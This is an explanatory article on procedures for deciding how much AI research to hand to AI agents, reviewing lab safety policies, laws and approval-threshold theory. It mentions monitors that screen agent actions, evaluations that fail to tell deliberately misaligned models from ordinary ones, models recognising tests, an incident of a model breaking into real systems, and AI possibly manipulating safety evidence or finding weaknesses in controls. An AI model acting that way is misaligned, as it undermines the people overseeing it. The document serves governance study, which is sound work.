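# Decision checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews for AI research automation

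## What checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews are

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, including writing code, running experiments, choosing research directions and approving results. The companies that build the most capable models are handing more of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews are procedures meant to make someone decide, at points set in advance, how much of this work to hand over.

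Without such procedures, it is hard to find the moments when people decide to automate more of the research. An engineer gives an agent access to one more code repository because granting permission each time is tedious. A team raises the amount of computing power its agents may use. A manager drops the second reviewer for small changes, and a few months later people are counting larger changes as small. Each step may be sensible, and somebody probably agreed to it, but nobody decided to automate the research as a whole. The steps still add up. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

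Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat automation as a matter of degree, from using AI to suggest hypotheses up to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. There is therefore no natural point at which to stop and ask whether to automate further. Automation also tends to increase, because an agent is idle while it waits for a person. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that is right, removing every wait would let the same session finish in a fifth of the time, and anyone who wants to keep a wait has to justify the time it adds.

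### The three devices

A checkpoint is a defined point where work must stop until a named person or body allows it to continue. A default-off authorization is a permission that does not exist until someone grants it and that expires on a set date unless someone renews it. A sunset clause sets that date; the term comes from legislation, where some laws expire unless the legislature renews them. In a sunset review, reviewers decide before the expiry date whether to renew, change or end the authorization.

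A company could use all of these on the same permission. They still do different jobs:

| | What triggers a decision | Who decides | If nobody acts | When the matter returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Somebody wants to take the work past a defined point | The named person or body | The work stays where it is | At the next defined point, if there is one |
| Default-off authorization | A request for the permission, then its approaching end date | Whoever holds the power to grant it | The permission never starts, or it lapses | At every expiry |
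| Sunset review | A date in the calendar, some time before expiry | The same grantor, on evidence that reviewers have gathered | The permission lapses under its sunset clause | Once in every term |

It matters what happens when nobody acts, because busy organisations leave many things undone. A checkpoint holds work back until somebody approves it, but the permission then continues indefinitely unless somebody withdraws it. A default-off authorization ends unless somebody renews it. A periodic review with no expiry date is weaker than either, because the permission continues if the reviewers never meet or cannot agree.

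A fixed ban settles every case the same way in advance, so there is no checkpoint to pass, no authorization to apply for and nothing for a review to reopen. With plain reporting, other people learn what the agents are doing, but nobody has to approve the work before it proceeds, and a bad report doesn't end a permission or bring it up for renewal.

### One compute budget under each device

In a hypothetical lab, AI agents design small training experiments. An engineer must approve each launch and nearly always does, but the agents sit idle after the engineer goes home at six. The head of research proposes letting the agents launch experiments without human approval, up to a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours a week (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). If the lab has no checkpoint, default-off authorization or sunset review, this change only requires editing a configuration file. The limit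 might start at 500 GPU-hours and rise gradually, and a year later nobody could say when people stopped approving the lab's experiments.

Suppose the lab has a checkpoint at any increase in the hours agents may use without approval. The limit stays at zero until two named people, say the head of research and the head of safety, agree to raise it. They might ask which experiments the agents would have launched last month, and who would have noticed a bad one. If they agree to 10,000 hours, they review the limit again only when somebody asks for more, such as 20,000. They do not review it when a much more capable model starts using the same 10,000 hours, or when the team stops reading the results, because neither event increases the limit.

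The lab also has to choose carefully what it counts. A limit on each experiment, with no weekly total, would let agents launch a thousand experiments that each fall just under the limit. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, whether the agents act alone or in groups able to coordinate. Including these groups closes the loophole.

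As a default-off authorization, the same budget comes with an end date. The two heads grant 10,000 hours a week for 90 days. On the ninety-first day, the scheduling software refuses any launch that an engineer has not approved, unless the two have renewed the budget. Renewal makes them reconsider the budget in light of changes that no checkpoint anticipated, but it also requires a decision every quarter even if nothing has changed. The lab can also revoke the permission before its term ends, for example if the agents waste the budget in week three. But someone must be willing to revoke it, whereas it lapses without anyone having to act.

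A sunset review requires the two heads to look at evidence before they renew the budget. Without one, they could sign the next grant in a minute. In week ten, somebody starts collecting records of how many experiments ran, how many of them a person would have refused, what they cost, and whether the engineers can still handle approvals by hand. The two heads use these records to decide whether to renew the budget, shrink it or let it end. The lab would have to settle beforehand who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the records are inconclusive. Ending the budget is realistic only while the lab can still do the work without it at an acceptable cost.

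### How much of the work agents already do

The usual scale for measuring delegation comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and proposes an automation level for each. AL0 means no AI involvement, AL1 and AL2 cover lighter kinds of help, and AL5 means full autonomy. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. The invented lab's proposal would move the launching of small experiments from AL4 to close to AL5 for as long as the budget lasts.

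*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at "AI collaborates" (AL3) or higher. None of the measured work was at AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. The speed of the move to AL4, where people mostly supervise and approve, stands out.

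The figures call for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and because the shares are averages. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. They add that Epoch AI's list covers decisions such as which experiment to run next or whether to commit a large amount of compute, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A lab that dropped one of its reviews might therefore see no change in its score.

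The one substantial outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of this.

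Automation levels measure how much of a task agents do. Pistillo and colleagues instead look at which functions people have delegated, and divide these into execution, review and decision-making.

Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code or generating training data, and they judge that companies are close to handing it over entirely. A similar division of labour appears outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

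Review means checking what agents have done, both for harmful behaviour and for quality. AI systems now do most of the checking for harmful behaviour. At Anthropic, software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters). According to Pistillo and colleagues, other monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. This screening is no substitute for a checkpoint because it covers only single actions, which leaves nobody deciding how much the agents may do.

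Decision-making has two parts. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them. Authorization means approving go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, or weakening the oversight of agents. The invented lab's budget is part of direction-setting because it determines which ideas agents can test without asking, but granting or raising that budget is authorization, the part of decision-making to which all three devices apply.

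People still make most of these decisions. They set the higher-level research directions, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers who run the companies' safety policies make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Agents have started to take over some of the work of directing research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was choosing the direction. Pistillo and colleagues also found it unclear which decisions companies regard as non-delegable, meaning reserved for humans however capable the agents become. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but it did not name them.

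### Rubber-stamping

Requiring human approval achieves little if the approver rubber-stamps proposals, which means approving them without a judgment that could have led to rejection. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If the invented lab's agents proposed only sensible experiments, a careful engineer would approve them all, and so would an engineer who never read the proposals. Their decisions would differ only on a bad proposal, and bad proposals may be rare. Rubber-stamping is therefore hard to detect from outside, and probably hard for the approver to notice too.

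AI agents can produce more work than people have time to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and employees have responded by building tools to keep track of it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers in this position can either approve work they have not properly examined or pass the review to more agents. They quote one company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

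Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a signature from someone who can no longer follow the work is not oversight, even if the rules give them full power to refuse. They also note that a company capable of oversight may still skip it to save money or through negligence.

Commercial pressure also makes it hard to refuse. Whoever refuses the compute budget slows the lab down while its competitors carry on, and usually works for the company that wants a yes. Refusing is even harder at renewal, because by then the agents have been running for 90 days and people have planned around them. But a named approver has a reputation to lose, and under a default-off rule the people who want the agents running have to ask, so the request at least reaches somebody. How much this helps depends on whether approvers under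 such pressure make decisions that could have gone the other way or just sign off, which is an empirical question. AI companies have little experience with expiring permissions for their own research, so much of the evidence has to come from fields that have used similar measures for longer, such as legislatures and drug regulators.

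## What company policies, laws and proposals require

AI companies already work under written rules about automated research, some set by the companies themselves and some by governments. Most of the company policies and laws described here apply once a model reaches a certain level of capability, and require the company to assess it, report on it or guard it more closely. Few address how much research people then hand to the model. None makes a permission to automate research expire, and any end dates they contain apply to restrictions.

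### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary safety framework that links AI capabilities to safeguards. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December. The framework contains a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic treats as crossed in either of two situations.

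Anthropic's substitution criterion is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Its other criterion, acceleration, requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

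Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling a year's gain, because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate must match two baseline years, so it requires a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic measures against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

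Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count it as acceleration if agents only offset a decline in the improvements that people find, so that the overall pace stays flat. This applies even if progress would be dramatically slower without the agents. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones still, and a flat trend is poor evidence of that. The choice is defensible for that purpose, but it means that agents could take over a large part of the research without triggering the acceleration test.

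Anthropic has since decided that it has met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company judged that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

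METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of 15 July were already past the threshold, while agreeing that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". So for almost four months, well-informed people could reasonably have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Because it is so hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed, the company has a lot of discretion over when to raise the question.

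### What crossing it sets off

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for trouble, and to assess Claude's behaviour systematically. It also plans to make its own attempts to break its safeguards more productive than those of outsiders it pays to find flaws. It will report on all this, and at least one external party will review the reports.

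These plans are substantial, but none of them stops or limits the agents' work, and that work can continue even if the plans are not finished. The threshold therefore serves as a warning rather than a checkpoint.

Anthropic also sets out what it thinks every developer should do at this point, and these recommendations are much stricter than its own plans. A developer that wants to proceed should make a strong argument that thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe. Internal controls should stop insiders, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on using the models. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because they may by then be doing much of the risk analysis. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers do not. It argues that if one company paused while the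 others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy had included a commitment to pause.

Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
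- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor merely adopts one markedly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two of these are real checkpoints on paper, but they apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and the company concedes that it will often lack that information. In a close race with secretive competitors, which is roughly the present situation, they might never apply.

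A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. A company can apparently meet the threshold through its expectations, as Anthropic did in November, while its newest released model stays outside the definition. The promise for a company in the lead partly closes this gap because it also covers models that are about to exist. The remaining gap still makes the practical effect of the November announcement hard to work out. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

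### Who decides, and when the question returns

The Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, is the closest thing to a periodic review in the company's framework. Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance.

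In one case, the board and the trust must themselves approve a decision to go ahead. This applies when the argument for it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the idea that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. Requiring more approval here is sensible because almost anyone who wants to proceed can argue that competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's reports cover all its publicly released models and some internal ones, including at least any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than anything it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, which may come after the model has started work. For internal deployments between reports, Anthropic discusses in retrospect how it made the decision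 and whether it still seems reasonable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review process that comes before internal deployment. This review is a checkpoint for the model, but people can give the model much more work after it passes.

If the invented lab adopted Anthropic's framework and doubled its agents' compute allowance from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours a week, with the same model, no clause would specifically require a new approval. If it dropped human review of the agents' code, its obligations would depend on whether its Risk Report had described that review as a precaution. Anthropic commits either to keep the precautions described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report, so readers could learn of the change months after it happened.

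Like a sunset review, this cycle has a regular date, evidence and named people, but it has no expiry. If a report came out late, or if it were damning and the two executives disagreed with it, the agents would keep working. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version, has about 30 days to comment and can disagree in public, but cannot withhold permission. A separate review, roughly once a year, examines whether the company followed its own procedures.

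Anthropic may soon add firmer requirements. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the November filing raised possible changes to the policy to keep humans in control of developing frontier (most capable) models. Anthropic also told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive generations without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The policy changes would be the natural place to add mandatory human approval of "certain decisions", which the company has said it is considering, but it has given no date for the changes. An October roadmap set a date of 15 January 2027 for a broader policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

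However a policy is worded, the approvers will work for a company with shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The same test suits the authority to pause research, perhaps even better, because customers never see the research and nobody outside the company would notice if a pause didn't happen.

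### A wait that ends by itself

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a restriction on using AI in AI research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the restriction among several voluntary steps, which it describes as experiments and does not commit Anthropic to permanently.

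The wait is usefully timed because it comes when a more capable model arrives, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. But Anthropic has not required a decision as part of the wait. The new model may join the research on day 15 unless somebody objects, so automation increases by default. A default-off authorization would keep the model out until somebody approved its use.

Amodei defends the short wait by saying that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the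 loss of control. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and he wants the company to stop altogether.

His arithmetic counts the wait only as lost time. Two weeks could be worth more than that if people used them to test the model and were free to keep it off the work afterwards, but nearly worthless otherwise. Anthropic committed to the delay in its announcement but did not specify how it would use the time. Older models can also continue the same research during the delay, and the company decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety.

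Amodei wants the law to go further and require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, which would let someone outside the company hold a model back. But the agency would have to act to extend it, so if it were short-staffed or undecided, the model would go into use on schedule.

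### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That level calls for stronger security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

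OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. This is a stricter stop than anything in Anthropic's plan for its own threshold, but it applies much later. Anthropic's threshold is roughly double the normal pace of progress, while OpenAI's is roughly five times. Although the two companies measure progress differently, a lab could automate a great deal of its research between those points. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

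The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes models that have substantially accelerated AI progress from models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Before releasing a model that has reached either level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Of the three companies' rules, this comes closest to a checkpoint on research automation, because wide use of the model inside the company triggers the review. However, the trigger depends on what counts as "large-scale", and there is no obvious point at which a deployment that grows a little every week meets that description.

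### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months.

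The California law thus assumes that somebody decides to use a model extensively, though often nobody makes that decision. It lets the company choose who decides and what "extensively" means. A stronger provision is the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which also applies when a developer breaks its own published framework. California could therefore fine a company for ignoring expiring permissions it had written into its framework. The company could also remove those permissions, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

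In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to continue developing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They also set points during development for further checks, which can be based on time, training compute or what the model has access to. Checks based on access would suit research agents well. However, each company judges for itself what is acceptable, and the code builds on a law about models placed on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model used only inside the company.

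Two American measures rely on outside scrutiny of AI companies. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, encourages companies to host embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. Amodei notes that Anthropic had already committed to this and has begun working with some evaluators. Such evaluators would be well placed to notice research automation gradually expanding, but access alone does not give them the right to stop it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Under the bill's sunset clause, the testing programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

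The table sorts the main provisions by the questions that separate checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews.

| | What triggers a decision | Who decides | If nobody acts | When the matter returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research threshold | Progress at double the baseline, observed or expected, or models able to replace its researchers | Anthropic | Automated research continues | In the next Risk Report |
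| Anthropic, Risk Reports | The calendar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also board and trust | Existing uses continue | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | No decision required | Nobody | The model may join capability research on day 15 | With the next frontier model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | A model reaches High or Critical | Company leadership | At Critical, development stays halted | When a model reaches a new level |
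| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Release or large-scale internal deployment of a model at a critical level | The company | The deployment waits | No expiry date |
| California SB 53 | The company's decision to use a model extensively | The company | Existing uses continue | Quarterly summaries, yearly review of the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Check points that the company sets | The company | It may not proceed without accepting the risk | At later check points |

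### Proposals that tie permission to autonomy

Several authors outside the companies have proposed regulating the handover of decisions from people to AI. In a 2025 paper on levels of autonomy for AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates. An independent body would examine an agent and the setting it works in, and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The levels are defined by the user's role, which ranges from operator to observer. A lab that wanted its staff to observe an agent instead of approving its actions would have to apply for a new certificate. Otherwise, that change could happen gradually, without anyone at the lab deciding on it.

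A Chinese scheme applies similar thinking to AI research in particular. The Economic Observer published it, and Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself", reprinted it in July. The article criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for regulating by model capability and catastrophic risk while leaving the loop of self-improvement in one piece. It proposes five tiers:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra restrictions.
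2. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and change a model's structure face limits on resources and compulsory outside testing.
4. Systems that carry out most of the research process need a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Complete self-improvement without supervision is prohibited in principle, and every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

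Four gates apply across the tiers. The capability gate limits an AI system's permission to modify itself and do original research, and the resource gate controls its access to critical resources. The evaluation gate separates the stages of the work so that no single system can propose a change, make it and judge the result. The deployment gate requires humans to approve every major change.

The evaluation gate is the most original of these, because it would still do some good if the human approvers signed whatever reached them. The tiers are harder to apply than to define. The project in which Anthropic's agents designed every experiment looks like tier three. Claude leads about a quarter of the work, so the company as a whole seems short of tier four, but one research team inside it could be well into that tier. The tier-four licence comes with continuous auditing but has no stated term,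 so it would last until someone revoked it.

Other proposals focus less on permission. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers continue to understand how their systems are trained and tested as agents take over the process, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's 2025 primer on internal deployment, recommends oversight boards and internal policies on who may use a model and for what. A company could include expiring permissions in such a usage policy without waiting for legislation.

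Another approach is to limit the overall speed of AI development. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, which introduces work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities, and identifies the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in that debate. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each lab work out how fast it could safely improve its capabilities under its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. This limit applies no matter which of many small delegations caused a speed-up, an advantage over counting tasks or GPU-hours. But the lab needs to measure its own speed in time, and Anthropic has told investors that it has failed to do so before. Forethought also allows an exception when keeping the promise would leave a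 lab behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

Amodei's outline for legislation has no such exception for the companies it would cover, which are those at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, they would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up. Together with the longer waiting period, these rules would give outsiders several chances to refuse a model before it becomes part of the company's daily work. The outline is still at an early stage, and once a model had passed, the company could keep expanding what its agents do with it until the next model arrived.

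## Theory: who must prove what, and what speed does to a review

Few of these policies specify how sure an approver must be before saying yes. An approver can start with decision theory, using the sizes of the possible gain and loss to work out the highest risk worth accepting.

### The approval threshold

Suppose a lab is considering giving its agents more autonomy. The expansion brings a benefit B if it turns out to be safe and a loss L if it turns out to be harmful, and the approver thinks harm has probability p. On average, approving is worth (1 − p)B − pL. Refusing leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Approving is therefore better only if (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which rearranges to:

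p < B/(B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An expansion with a 10% risk is above that threshold, and approving it is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 on average. An approver who asks only whether it will probably be fine would still approve it, because it would go well nine times out of ten.

Doctors use the same rule when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With the same numbers, a doctor would need to be 95% sure of the disease, just as the lab needs to be 95% sure of safety.

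They also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss, which a lab could easily do. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might never do damage. If p is the chance that the agents are misaligned, L should be the average loss from misaligned agents, including harmless ones. If p is the chance of a disaster, L should be the full loss from it. A lab that combined the chance of disaster with the average loss would account twice for the chance that misaligned agents do no harm, and so approve too much.

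The threshold also depends on whose losses the approver counts. If outsiders would bear most of the damage and the lab's leaders counted only a tenth of it, L would fall from 19 to 1.9 and the threshold would rise from 5% to about 34%. Two honest approvers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still differ sevenfold in the risk they accept. Nobody knows B or L precisely for AI research, so the formula is mostly useful for making approvers state their assumptions.

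### Burden and standard of proof

In this example, 5% is the standard of proof. The burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence does not show which side of 5% the risk is on. *Burden of Proof*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (2012), analyses licensing decisions and concludes that once there is a single threshold, the default doesn't matter except in exact ties. That is correct for a tribunal that can always settle on one best estimate. But a lab's approvers may only be able to narrow the risk to between 2% and 12%, in which case the default matters a great deal.

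| What the evidence shows about the risk | Off unless shown to be below 5% | On unless shown to be above 5% | On unless shown to be above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3% | On | On | On |
| 2–12% | Off | On | On |
| 15–25% | Off | Off | On |
| 60–80% | Off | Off | Off |

When the estimate is 2–12%, the outcome under a 5% standard depends on which side has the burden of proof, because the range includes 5%. When the estimate is 15–25%, the whole range is above 5%, so the approvers know enough to apply that standard, and the expansion can go ahead only under the looser standard of 50%.

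People arguing about defaults often change the default and the risk threshold at the same time. One side wants agents off unless somebody shows that the risk is below 5%, and the other wants them on unless somebody shows that it is above 50%. The default then decides every case in between. With the stakes assumed here, an expansion with a 20% risk is worth −3 on average, yet the permissive rule would allow it. A 50% standard makes sense only when the possible loss is no bigger than the possible benefit. Kaplow similarly criticizes the "more likely than not" rule used in civil courts for leaving out the stakes. The best threshold for a licence can be much higher or much lower than 50%.

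The burden of proof can also shift without anyone rewriting the rules, as it did before the Challenger launch in 1986, when engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. And a policy can assign the burden without setting a standard, in which case a team only has to satisfy whoever makes the decision. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, a safety case is adequate if the added likelihood of severe harm has fallen to "an acceptable level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for leaving too much discretion at the time of the decision.

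### What could meet the burden

Under a default-off rule, the people who want the expansion must produce the evidence. The most natural evidence is a period in which the agents had the permission and nothing went wrong, but rare failures take a long time to show up. If the risk of a failure were 5% in each 90-day term, a lab would need 59 clean terms, more than fourteen years, before the chance of such a record arising by luck fell below 5%. Running many teams in parallel would shorten the wait only if their failures were independent, and agents built on the same model will tend to fail in the same ways.

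A track record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts, in which staff found a fourth incident in August. That incident dated from January, so the record had omitted it for about seven months.

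Evaluations are faster because testers can create the dangerous situation themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none in three Anthropic models, though the models could partly recognise the safety-relevant scenarios as tests.

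How much such a result should reassure an approver depends on how often a dangerous model would pass. Suppose the approver starts with a 10% risk and every safe model passes. If half of the dangerous models would also pass, a pass lowers the risk to 5.3%, still just over the threshold. If one in ten would pass, the risk falls to 1.1%. If they would all pass, the risk stays at 10%. This last case is plausible, because Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

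A written safety case can combine both kinds of evidence with an argument about safeguards. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used such documents, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the traditional methods rely on stable designs and known failure modes, which AI systems lack. A sound argument can also address the wrong danger. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), describes ways harm could still occur even if the company is right that its model lacks the awareness and stealth to scheme against it. In one, a researcher gives an agent a test environment with privileged access and an open internet connection.

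METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. An approver who required Anthropic to prove its conclusion fully would therefore have had to refuse approval. On automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before research is fully automated.

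All of this evidence gets weaker when a more capable successor arrives. The February argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. A successor may also have capabilities that invalidate the old argument. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a case based on access controls and monitoring becomes much harder to maintain once models exceed human ability in software engineering and cybersecurity, because they may find the weaknesses in those controls. If another AI system does the assessment, the developer has to justify trusting that system, and Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

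### The case against default-off

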